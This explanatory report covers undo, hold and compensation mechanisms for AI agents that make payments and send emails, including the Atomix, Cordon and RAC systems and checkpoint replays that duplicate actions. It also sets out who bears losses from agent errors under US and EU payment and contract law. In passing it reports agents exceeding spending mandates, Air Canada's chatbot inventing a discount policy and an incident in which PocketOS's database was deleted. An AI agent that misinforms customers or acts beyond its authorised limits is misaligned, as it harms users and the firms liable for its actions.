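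Card payments similarly work in two stages. When a guest checks in, a hotel can *authorise* €300 on the guest's card, which sets the money aside without collecting it. At checkout, the hotel can *capture* the €240 the guest owes, and the remaining €60 becomes available to the guest again. If the guest never stays, the hotel can cancel the authorisation. An unused authorisation also expires eventually.

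This gives the invoice firm limited protection. If the firm pays supplier K by card, K, as the seller, decides when to capture the payment and make it final. A payer has more control over a payment scheduled for later, provided the payment company lets it cancel before the execution time.

### A batch with one wrong amount

Suppose the firm pays its 40 invoices at 16:00, before the bank's cut-off. The warehouse's delivery records don't arrive until 18:00, so the firm holds the emails until it has compared the payments with the deliveries.

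1. At 16:00 the gate reserves €20,300 of the day's budget and sends the 40 payments.
2. The agent writes 40 notices, and the gate puts them in an *outbox*, a list of messages that it hasn't sent yet.
3. At 17:00 the provider confirms that it has handed all 40 payments to the bank. The gate now counts the reserved money as spent.
4. At 18:00 the delivery records confirm 39 payments. Supplier K billed €800 for eight boxes but delivered only five, worth €500.

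The gate releases 39 emails and holds K's. If the firm had made the whole batch a single saga, it would reverse 39 correct payments because of K's missing boxes. Each payment and its email should therefore form one unit. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise recommend grouping only effects that must become final together.

The firm should ask for €300 back rather than reverse the full €800 and pay €500 again, which would require two successful transfers instead of one. The refund request also needs its own idempotency key and its own permission, because the clerk approved paying K but not claiming money back from K. The refund then fails, and the next step depends on how it failed.

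| Result of the refund request | What the firm does next |
|---|---|
| The provider is temporarily unavailable | Repeats the request with the same key |
| No reply arrives | Finds out whether a refund is on its way before trying another method |
| The provider can't collect refunds from K's bank | Agrees with K to deduct €300 from the next invoice |
| K insists that it delivered eight boxes | Gives the case to a person as a dispute |

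If the firm deducted €300 while an earlier refund was still on its way, K would pay the money back twice. Until the firm has the €300 or an agreed deduction, it should record the invoice as "paid, €300 to recover". The held email is now wrong too, because it would confirm €800 as the correct amount. The firm should replace it with one that gives both figures and explains the difference.

### How Atomix decides when an action becomes final

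Atomix (Mohammadi et al.) combines holding back calls with compensating for them. For each tool, a developer writes an *adapter*, a short piece of code that specifies which records a call touches, how to undo the call, and its class of effect, which determines when the call runs.

| Class | Example | When the call runs | What happens if the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Reserving a hotel room | At once | Atomix runs the compensation |
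| Bufferable | Writing a local file | When the transaction commits | Atomix discards the call |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | When the transaction commits | Atomix discards the call |

While Atomix holds an email, the agent receives a reply that the email is queued. Holding an action is a problem when the agent needs its result. If Atomix holds a payment, for example, the agent can't put the provider's payment number in the notice, because the payment hasn't happened yet. The firm would have to use a separate transaction for the notice or have the gate insert the number later.

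**Sealing.** The software that runs the agent seals a transaction once all its calls have finished. The transaction then can't take on new reads or effects, and Atomix aborts the transaction if one arrives. Otherwise, Atomix might send an email while the same task still had a step that could fail.

**The commit rule.** Each transaction has a number *e* that gives its place in the order. Each record *r*, such as supplier K's entry, has a counter called its *frontier*. The software raises the frontier to *e* only after every transaction with a lower number that touches the record has finished. A sealed transaction can commit only if

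frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every record *r* that it read or may change.

Suppose transaction 7 changes supplier K's bank account number, while transaction 8 has read the old number and is about to pay K. The frontier of K's entry can't reach 8 until transaction 7 has finished, so the payment waits. When transaction 7 commits, the version number of K's entry goes up. Atomix detects that transaction 8 relied on an outdated version, aborts it and retries it with the new account number. A payment to supplier L touches different records, so it doesn't have to wait for transaction 7.

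On an abort, Atomix discards the calls it has held and compensates for the ones that have run, in reverse dependency order. It then labels each effect "clean" if the compensation worked, or "leaked" if an irreversible action had already gone out. The label is "unresolved" if the compensation failed, was missing or left a cost behind, so K's refund would be unresolved. In a test where compensations failed 30% of the time, these labels were correct in all 600 trials. With labelling off, Atomix reported 36 failed clean-ups as clean.

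None of these rules checks whether an action is a good idea. An €800 payment for five boxes would follow every rule about order and sealing. Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 actions with invalid content, and it committed all of them. After they added a separate content check, it committed none.

### What the tests of Atomix found

Mohammadi and colleagues ran an agent using GPT-4.1 on online-shop tasks and made its tool calls fail at random. They counted a task as a clean success only if the agent completed it with no leftover, duplicate or uncompensated effects. When each call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix had a clean success rate of 57%, while six of the seven other methods had rates between 0% and 7%.

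The seventh was *checkpoint replay*, which restores the agent's saved state after a failure and runs the agent again. It reached 53% (16 of 30 tasks), a statistical tie with Atomix, which reached 17 of 30. The two also statistically tied in a larger test of 114 runs at a 10% fault rate, where Atomix reached 59% and checkpoint replay 54%.

Atomix's lead over the other methods depended on the type of fault. It was large when a tool had acted but its reply was lost, and small for duplicate deliveries. It also narrowed when faults came in bursts of three, with Atomix reaching 67% and an agent with no protection reaching 60%. The researchers wrote simplified versions of the competing methods for one test program, so the results compare techniques rather than commercial products.

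Atomix and checkpoint replay differed more clearly in a test of irreversible actions. A task was supposed to send an email only if it succeeded. The researchers made the task fail 500 times, for five different reasons, and counted the emails it sent anyway.

| Method | Invalid emails sent in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel, with commands written for email | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
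| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails in a parallel test, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything. Try-confirm-cancel did as well as Atomix but needed about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Atomix depends on developers classifying tools correctly, as the last row of the table shows. If a developer puts the email tool in the wrong class, Atomix may send the email before the rest of the task has succeeded. Adapters can also list too few records, which let conflicting changes through in 66 of 200 trials in another test. Listing too many caused no violations and only made transactions wait. A firm that is unsure about a tool should therefore class it as irreversible and list every record it might touch. Atomix's guarantee covers only calls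 that go through an adapter.

### Holding everything, or compensating for everything

Cordon, a system by Chen and colleagues, holds every external action, even one that a later request could undo, until it has checked the whole task. The agent works on a shadow copy of its files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains an API key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal, but the record shows that the message depends on a secret, so Cordon can stop it before release.

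In 45 workflows with a harmful effect, Cordon stopped all 45 effects in time. Simple versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon addresses, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar ones. Success rates on ordinary tasks were about the same with and without Cordon. When someone approved every risky action, average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval.

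Cordon also restored local files after a failed step, and the agent could then continue correctly in all 15 trials. It couldn't in any trial with a simple restore using Git, a standard tool for tracking versions of files, because Git left behind files it wasn't tracking. But these files were under Cordon's control, and Cordon doesn't guarantee that it can undo a message it has already released. After a crash, it resends such a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

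RAC lets actions run immediately and keeps a log. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally compensates for all the actions in reverse order. It also adds a summary of what it did to the agent's context, so the model doesn't have to work out how to recover.

| System | External actions that a later request can undo | External actions that no request can undo |
|---|---|---|
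| Atomix | Run at once; compensated if the task fails | Wait for the commit |
| Cordon | Wait for a check of the whole task | Wait for a check of the whole task |
| RAC | Run at once; compensated if recovery fails | Run at once |

Holding back a hotel reservation with Cordon avoids having to cancel it later, but the room may sell out in the meantime. With Atomix, the agent gets the room immediately, but the hotel may later see the booking cancelled.

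On complex problems, the RAC paper reports 1.5 to 8 times better speed and token use than recovery methods in which a language model plans the repair. One such planner, running without limits, used 5 million tokens and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations. RAC was slower on telecom support tasks, taking 58 seconds to the planner's 32, but it completed 99% of them, while the planner mostly transferred customers to a human.

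RAC's hardest test was a group booking in which the third of three flights always failed and the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC cancelled both in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The RAC paper gives hallucinations as the suspected cause. With so few runs, the difference between the models may be chance, but two successes in six is too low a rate for an invoice firm. RAC can use a language model to identify which command undoes which, and it did so in most of the tests. Having a developer specify these pairs in advance would remove that source of error.

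RAC also treats a tool without a known compensation as having no side effects. This avoids errors for harmless commands such as printing text to a screen, but it means a rollback could skip a sent email without warning. In the published algorithm, a failed compensation ends the rollback with an error report. If K's refund failed, RAC would leave all the earlier steps in place until someone read the report. A safer version would still attempt the compensations that don't depend on the failed one, and would list every failure.

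Patil and colleagues proposed an undo function for language-model programs in 2024, before any of the three systems appeared. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, their system, GoEX, undoes actions and confines damage where the tools support this. Such functions are still uncommon. The survey *Always-On Agents* calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the life cycle of an agent's stored state.

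### Why restoring the agent can repeat its actions

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's state, such as its conversation and its progress through a task. Some systems also save project files or a whole virtual machine. Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint at 10:00, pays K at 10:04 and crashes at 10:05. Restoring the checkpoint removes the agent's record of the payment but doesn't reverse the payment. The agent then finds an approved invoice that appears unpaid, so it pays K again.

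Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tested whether changing the order of an action and its checkpoint update would help recovery. They built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and caused a failure between the two steps. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first, typically because the agent repeated it, and in 93 when the update came first, because the agent could skip an action that had never happened.

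Both orders fail because the agent records the action as either done or not done, and after a crash that record may be wrong. The invoice firm's gate avoids this by saving the request and key before sending, without recording whether the payment happened. It can then use them to repeat the request safely, as long as the provider recognises the key.

Repeated external actions were rare in the larger part of the study, where Wu and colleagues found lost records of external effects in 40 of 1,735 runs (2.3%). But few of the tasks involved lasting actions at outside services, so the rate could be much higher for an agent that pays invoices all day.

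Restored agents also tend to rewrite their requests. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACRFence* that protection against duplicates usually relies on the caller repeating the same request. A language model may instead produce a slightly different one, for example with a new reference number, which a bank would then treat as a new transfer. In their experiment, all ten restored runs duplicated the action, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that an external action would happen only once.

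Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible action in a log kept outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request had the same purpose as an earlier one, the system would return the stored reply without running the request. If the purpose differed, the system would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. They haven't built this yet, and they acknowledge that the language model could make mistakes. The invoice firm doesn't need such a model for payments, because its gate gives invoice 117 the same key however a restored agent words the request.

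Restoring an agent from a saved state can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. Services that checked only the signature accepted the approval again, while services that kept a list of used approvals rejected it. The invoice firm is protected because its gate records used approvals, and restoring the agent doesn't change that record.

Documentation doesn't reliably tell developers what a system will repeat. Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks in *Resume Means Resume*. CrewAI's documentation promises that a restored run won't repeat completed work, but CrewAI reran completed steps that had external effects. LangGraph didn't repeat recorded work after a pause for human input, but did after a real crash. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that earlier work may run again and that they must make it safe to repeat.

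One approval can also trigger the same action several times even when no earlier state is restored. When several processes resumed the same paused task at once, nearly all of them carried out the approved action. Ten copies of the invoice agent could therefore make ten payments on one approval. Khan fixed this with a shared record where the first process claims the approval and the others are refused before they run anything.

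### What compensation cannot reach

If K refunds the €300 but the provider charges €2 for the original payment and €5 for the refund, the firm has lost €7. Payments in a foreign currency can lose more, because the exchange rate may have changed. Atomix labels these remaining losses as unresolved, which is better than counting the refund as a complete reversal.

**Messages that someone has read.** If the firm emails K another supplier's prices by mistake, K will still know them after deleting the email.

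**Third parties may have acted.** K may have used the extra €300 to pay its own subcontractor. The firm's claim is against K, so the firm can't recover the money from the subcontractor, and K may need time to find it elsewhere.

**Dependent actions.** According to the RAC paper, other agents may already have used data from an agent that later failed, which can make their actions invalid too. Suppose the firm's accounting agent has used the €800 in a tax return. A €300 refund corrects the bank balance but leaves the tax return wrong. To find such cases, the firm needs a record of which later actions used which earlier results, such as the one Cordon keeps.

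Undoing an action can cause new harm once later work depends on it. After PocketOS's database was deleted, its customers spent a Saturday rebuilding bookings. Overwriting the current data with the recovered database would have erased any bookings entered since the deletion. Khan describes a system called DART that decides whether a rollback is still acceptable when later work depends on the state it would remove. It is often better to keep the current state and correct the errors in it, as with an amended tax return.

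### How to choose between holding, compensating and accepting

The firm can decide in advance for each kind of action:

1. Write down what it needs to know before the action becomes final, and when it will know it. If the information comes only from the action itself, as with a bank's confirmation of a payment, holding won't help.
2. Use a provisional version of the action if the provider offers one that lasts until the information arrives.
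3. Otherwise, compare the expected costs of holding the action, compensating for errors and accepting them.
4. Before relying on a compensation, establish which command it uses, until when it works, who may order it and what to do if it fails. Then test it with a small amount.
5. If every option costs too much, change the action.

For the comparison in step 3, let *h* be the cost of waiting for the check, *p* the chance that the check would find an error, and *L* the loss from that error. Let *c* be the cost of attempting a compensation and *f* the chance that it fails. The expected costs are then:

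- hold the action: *h*
- act now and compensate for errors: *p* · (*c* + *f* · *L*)
- act now and accept errors: *p* · *L*

The comparison leaves out errors that the check would miss, because they cost the same in all three cases. In the table, which uses illustrative figures, a compensation costs €15 and fails one time in ten.

| Action | Hold | Compensate | Accept | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
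| €500 payment due next week, 1% chance of a wrong account | About €0 | €0.65 | €5 | Hold |
| The same payment with a 2% discount that ends today | €10 | €0.65 | €5 | Pay now and compensate if necessary |
| €3 delivery charge, 10% chance that it is wrong, €5 to check | €5 | €1.53 | €0.30 | Accept |

Average costs are a poor guide when a single error could ruin the firm or seriously harm someone else. An email containing every supplier's bank details should wait for a check even if the formula favours sending it, because the firm can't estimate *L* with any confidence and no compensating action could make the details secret again.

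The firm can do more than allow or block an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) also lists pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the request, deferring it and rolling it back. For K's €800 invoice, the firm could have modified the request. If the warehouse had confirmed five boxes by 16:00 and was still looking for the other three, the gate could have paid €500 before the cut-off and held the remaining €300 until the search ended.

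## How disputed actions are resolved and who bears the loss

If supplier K insists that it delivered all eight boxes and refuses to return the €300, the firm can't get the money back by sending another request and has to persuade K, the payment provider or a court. Winning a dispute moves the loss to someone else without undoing the original payment. Who then bears the loss depends mostly on what went wrong.

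### Four different claims

| Claim | Example | What the person claiming has to show | Who would normally have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody authorised the action | A thief pays himself €500 with a stolen API key | The order didn't come from the firm or anyone acting for it | The bank or payment provider |
| The firm authorised the action by mistake | The agent reads €90 on an invoice as €900 | The supplier had no right to the extra €810 | The supplier, or perhaps the agent's developer |
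| The provider carried out a correct request wrongly | The gate requests €500 once and the provider pays it twice | What the request contained and what the provider did | The provider |
| The action harmed an outsider | The agent emails K's bank details to a competitor | The harm, and that the firm is responsible for it | The firm |

Payment law gives customers fairly strong rights in the first and third cases and much weaker ones in the second, which covers most agent mistakes. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that US law doesn't allow anyone to hold the agent itself legally responsible, so the agent never bears the loss.

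A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024 in a case about the fourth kind of claim. Vonk (2026), in *When your agent promises something that is not true*, recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a discount after his flight, although the airline had no such policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held that customers needn't check one part of a company's website against another. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a firm whose agent misinforms a supplier should expect the same outcome.

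### Consumer payments in the United States

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts but not from business accounts like the invoice firm's. According to the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the regulation applies to banks and to anyone else who holds a consumer's account. It also applies to companies that issue an *access device*, such as a card or code, and agree to provide transfers. A start-up that gives its users a wallet for their agents may therefore have the same duties as a bank.

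If a thief steals an access device, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it:

- Within two business days of learning of the theft, the consumer loses at most $50.
- After that, the limit is $500.
- If the consumer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, there is no limit on later losses that a timely report would have prevented.

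Under eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, even these amounts apply only if the bank has made certain disclosures. The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate a reported error, but it can take 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it provisionally credits the account.

These limits cover only unauthorised transfers. Under an official interpretation, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, a consumer who gives someone, such as a relative, an access device and permission to use it bears the whole loss if that person spends more than the consumer allowed. The consumer remains liable for that person's transfers until they notify the bank that the person may no longer make them.

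Backbase's *AI in banking* notes that whether an AI agent counts as such a delegate is still an open question. If the agent is merely the consumer's tool, the consumer made the transfer. If the company running the agent is the delegate, the interpretation applies directly. In both cases, the consumer bears the loss from a mistaken purchase. A court could still decide that the agent acted without authority, and *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns banks that their liability could increase greatly because of purchases by agents. Under the interpretation, a delegate's authority ends when the bank is notified, so a consumer who stops using an agent should tell the bank as well as the developer.

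Several large US banks have tried to settle who bears the loss through their terms. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that the two banks joined JPMorgan Chase in October in limiting what outside agents can do. Bank of America said it would keep its restriction while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) describes Citi's November terms, which make customers responsible for whatever an outside agent does with their accounts, even if hackers have taken it over. Customers who use Citi's own agents don't take on this liability. PNC and Citizens issued similar terms or warnings, and Wells Fargo followed, according to *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

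Bank terms that make consumers liable for losses involving their agents look most vulnerable where they cover hackers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, and the consumer didn't choose to trust a hacker who steals a password from an agent. A bank has a better case when the agent itself bought the wrong thing.

In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shifted losses to customers. Albu reports that officials had privately welcomed the banks' access restrictions but thought the law might need clarifying. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect lawsuits.

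### Business payments in the United States

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have enacted, covers most bank transfers by businesses. If the invoice firm banked in the US, the outcome of a disputed transfer would depend on three questions.

1. **Did the firm authorise the order?** Under the text in the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, an order counts as the firm's if the firm authorised it or the law of agency binds the firm to it. A firm that sets up software to order payments would find it hard to disown an order just because the software misread an invoice.
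2. **If not, did the bank follow an agreed security procedure?** The firm still bears the loss if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. The bank must also have obeyed any written restrictions from the firm on which orders to accept.
3. **Where did the thief get access?** The firm can still avoid the loss by proving that the thief was neither someone it had entrusted with payments nor someone who got the key from a source under its control.

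The firm therefore bears the loss if a thief copies the API key from the firm's gate, and the bank bears it if the thief steals the key from the bank. The firm also has a reason to put its limits in writing, because if it has instructed the bank to pay only accounts on a list and the bank pays a thief's unlisted account, the bank can't use the security procedure to justify keeping the firm's money.

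When the bank bears the loss, it must refund the payment with interest. The firm has a reasonable time to report the payment, at most 90 days after the bank notifies it. If the firm misses that deadline, it loses only the interest, but if it still hasn't reported the payment after a year, it loses the refund as well.

Article 4A also covers mistakes. Suppose the firm and the bank have agreed on an error-detection procedure under which the bank holds any payment more than five times the supplier's usual amount. The firm does its part, but the bank skips the check and sends $900 instead of $90. If the check would have caught the error, the firm owes the bank only $90, and the bank has to recover the rest from the supplier. Without such an agreement, the firm owes the full $900 and has to pursue the supplier itself.

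Article 4A applies to banks, so a firm that pays through a non-bank payment company has to rely largely on its contract with that company.

The recipient of a mistaken payment usually has to return it. In 2020 Citibank meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but accidentally sent nearly $900 million of its own money as well. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and a trial court let them keep it because Revlon owed them that much. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2022, partly because the debt wasn't due yet. The invoice firm might likewise struggle to recover an overpayment from a supplier it already owes money on another bill.

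### Contracts made by software

Payment law determines whether the bank can keep the firm's money, and contract law determines whether the firm owed it to the supplier. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 US states have enacted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. The firm therefore can't escape a bad order just by showing that nobody there read it.

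Under Section 10, if both sides agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, that side can cancel the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it. The section also protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. For example, a shopper who types 100 instead of 1 can cancel if the shop's program gave no chance to correct the number. The shopper must notify the shop promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them.

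In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood read the second rule more broadly, as letting customers reverse a purchase whenever their own shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct its error. That seems too generous, because the rule covers an error by the individual, and when an agent orders 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, the error is the agent's. The rule also wouldn't help the invoice firm, which isn't an individual. Their practical advice is still good, because a customer who reviews and approves an order will find it hard to dispute later.

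Other mistakes fall under general contract law. Stern and Greenwood give the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. The customer may be able to cancel the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, had a material effect on her and wasn't a risk she had accepted. In addition, either the hotel must have had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. If the agent left a note about a conference in Texas, the customer's case is much stronger.

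It is less clear whose knowledge counts when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. The court looked at what the program's author had known and found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake. This approach is harder to apply to a language model, because its developers can't foresee each order it places.

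The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, avoids that inquiry. It attributes a system's action as the parties agreed or, if they made no agreement, to the person who uses the system to take such actions. The other side may not rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A shop might therefore be unable to rely on a household's order for 100 self-heating mugs, but a supplier of office mugs probably could rely on an order of that size. Unlike UETA's rule for individuals, this rule covers errors that the system makes by itself. However, the Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

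### Payments in the European Union

The Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) still governs EU payments in late 2026. Member states' ambassadors approved the agreed text of its replacement in April, and a European Parliament committee did so in May, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). But PwC Legal's *EU's new payments framework* (2026) explains that the new rules apply only 21 months after they enter into force.

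Under PSD2, a customer must report an unauthorised or wrongly executed payment without undue delay and within 13 months of the debit. The payment provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A consumer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if a thief used a lost or stolen card or login, and the whole loss if the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If another company initiated the payment from the customer's account, the bank refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from that company if it was at fault, so the customer doesn't have to work out which company failed.

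The invoice firm has fewer guarantees because a business and its provider can agree on a different reporting deadline. They can also set aside the rules on who must prove that a payment was authorised and who is liable when a payment is executed wrongly, but not the duty to refund unauthorised payments.

PSD2 gives a firm little protection against mistakes in payments it authorised. The firm generally can't revoke an order once its payment provider has received it. If the firm supplied the wrong account number, the provider is treated as having paid correctly and need only make reasonable efforts to recover the money. The new regulation will shift some losses to providers. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that it links refunds to failures to monitor transactions. This should help more with fraud than with an agent that misreads a genuine invoice.

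### Card chargebacks and signed mandates

Card payments have an additional procedure. In a *chargeback*, the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant through the card network.

1. The cardholder complains to their bank, which classifies the complaint, for example as fraud, a wrong amount or missing goods.
2. The bank reclaims the money from the merchant's bank, which normally takes it from the merchant.
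3. The merchant accepts this or submits evidence, such as the order and proof of delivery.
4. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides.

The cardholder's bank often has 120 days to start a chargeback, depending on the network and the reason. Separately, US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50 and gives consumers 60 days to report a billing error in writing, counted from the first statement that shows it.

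The traditional reasons for a chargeback don't fit an agent's bad choice very well. If an agent orders trainers in the wrong size for $199 and the merchant delivers them, the merchant has charged the right amount and supplied what was ordered, so the customer has to use the shop's returns policy. Networks now let agents pay by card. Mastercard's Agent Pay, mentioned in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, admits approved agents, but approval doesn't show what the user asked the agent to buy. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) says a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

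Signed mandates, such as those in AP2, supply the missing record. If the user's mandate allows $200 and the agent spends $250, anyone can verify that the agent exceeded its limit. The mandate doesn't show that the user understood it, that a thief wasn't using the user's device, or that the agent chose sensibly within the limit. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) makes the last point by distinguishing authorization to spend from authorization to judge.

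Proving that an agent exceeded its spending mandate does not automatically win the dispute. If a court treats the agent as a delegate under Regulation E, the consumer cannot recover the overspend from the bank, however clear the mandate was. The mandate would then help mainly in a claim against the agent's developer. AP2 supplies evidence but leaves contracts, payment networks and the law to determine who bears the loss. An industry coalition and Meta have published a white paper on that gap. According to FS Vector's *Agentic Payments*, it covers how mandates could define an agent's authority and how liability would work under US consumer rules.

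### Liability caps in service terms

A firm with a good claim against its provider may still recover little, because many service terms cap the provider's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the payment provider charges €0.25 per payment and the firm makes 40 payments on each of 250 working days, for a total of €2,500 a year in fees. If the provider sends a whole day's payments, worth €20,000, to the wrong accounts and nobody can recover them, the firm can claim at most €2,500 under such a cap.

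Under both Article 4A and PSD2, a provider can't use such a cap, or any other term, to avoid refunding an unauthorised payment. But PSD2 lets businesses agree to reduce the provider's liability for executing a payment wrongly. Article 4A also excludes knock-on losses, such as a halt in production after a late payment, unless the bank has accepted liability for them in writing.

Stern and Greenwood found that many language model providers require companies that build agents to cover certain claims without any cap, but make no similar promise in return. A developer could then owe its customer a large sum, owe the provider more, and recover nothing from either. The customer should therefore check whether the developer has insurance or collateral to back its promises.

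### Who should bear an agent's mistake

One argument for making users bear the losses is that they choose the agent, give it access and benefit from its work, much as an employer benefits from an employee's. Liability would also give them a reason to set limits. But most consumers can't judge how often an agent makes mistakes. Citi's exemption for its own agents also weakens the argument, because it means a consumer's legal risk for the same task depends on who wrote the software.

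Developers can test an agent on thousands of tasks, fix recurring errors and include the cost of the remaining ones in the price. They have little reason to do so if their terms pass every loss to users. But a developer can't tell whether a customer who complains about a purchase gave bad instructions or regrets it. According to Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, it is unclear how courts will apply product liability, consumer protection and agency law to AI.

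A merchant can question an order for 100 mugs and can resell returned mugs at little cost. But it shouldn't have to pay for an error it had no reason to notice, such as a wrong shoe size.

The payment firm could bear the loss. Banks can spread losses over millions of customers and detect patterns that no single customer can. Zeltser argues that liability has already pushed banks four times towards securing their customers' devices, and expects the same with agents. The main objection is that a bank can't check an instruction it never received. If it must pay anyway, it may block agents, as several banks have begun to do.

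The strongest arguments about who should bear a loss all depend on who could have prevented the error with reasonable effort. A payment company that receives a $200 mandate and approves $250 should bear the excess, since comparing two numbers is easy. If the agent misreads a clear instruction, the developer is better able to prevent the error than the user or the bank. A user who allows "anything up to $200" should normally bear the loss from an unwise purchase for $199. Current US law doesn't apply this principle consistently, because liability depends mainly on whether the customer gave someone access.

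### A payment of €900 instead of €90

Suppose supplier K bills the invoice firm €90 but receives €900 on Monday. The payment was below €2,000 and went to a known account, so no clerk reviewed it. The firm's provider is in the EU and has kept PSD2's standard rules in its contract with the firm. The overpayment has two possible explanations.

| | The agent misread the invoice | The provider made the error |
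|---|---|---|
| Original invoice | €90 | €90 |
| Request in the gate's log | €900 | €90 |
| Provider's signed receipt | Contains the digest of a €900 request | Contains the digest of a €90 request |
| Bank statement | €900 | €900 |
| Kind of claim | Authorised by mistake | Wrong execution |
| Who owes the firm €810 | K | The provider |

The firm finds the provider's error on Tuesday morning, when it compares Monday's requests with the bank statement. The comparison does not reveal the agent's error because the request and the debit are both for €900. The firm finds that error only on Thursday, when a clerk happens to check the payment against the original invoice.

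In both cases the firm should notify the provider the same day, although PSD2 allows up to 13 months. The notice should give the payment number, the idempotency key, both amounts and the correction the firm wants, with copies of the invoice, request, receipt and statement. The firm should also ask K in writing to keep the €810 available, and shouldn't deduct it from K's next bill until it knows that no refund is coming.

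**If the agent misread the invoice**, the provider will probably answer that it carried out the order exactly as it received it, which is a good defence. It may offer to ask K's bank to return the money, but K can refuse. If K refuses, the firm has to claim the €810 from K as money K had no right to. Under German law, it normally has three years to do so from the end of the year in which it learned of the error. K has few grounds to object unless another of its invoices is due, in which case it may be able to set the €810 against that bill. Most suppliers would agree to a refund or a deduction because they want to keep the customer.

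**If the provider made the error**, its first answer may be the same, because its own records may show an order for €900. The signed receipt proves the error because it contains the digest of the €90 request. Without the receipt, the provider would have to prove that it recorded and executed the payment correctly. If the contract moved this burden to the firm, the firm's case would be much harder, because it would have only its own log as evidence against the provider's. Once the firm has established the error, the provider must restore the €810 without undue delay and can then pursue K itself.

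If K becomes insolvent before anyone recovers the money, the provider bears the loss from its own error. The firm bears most of the loss from the agent's error, unless it can recover something from the developer.
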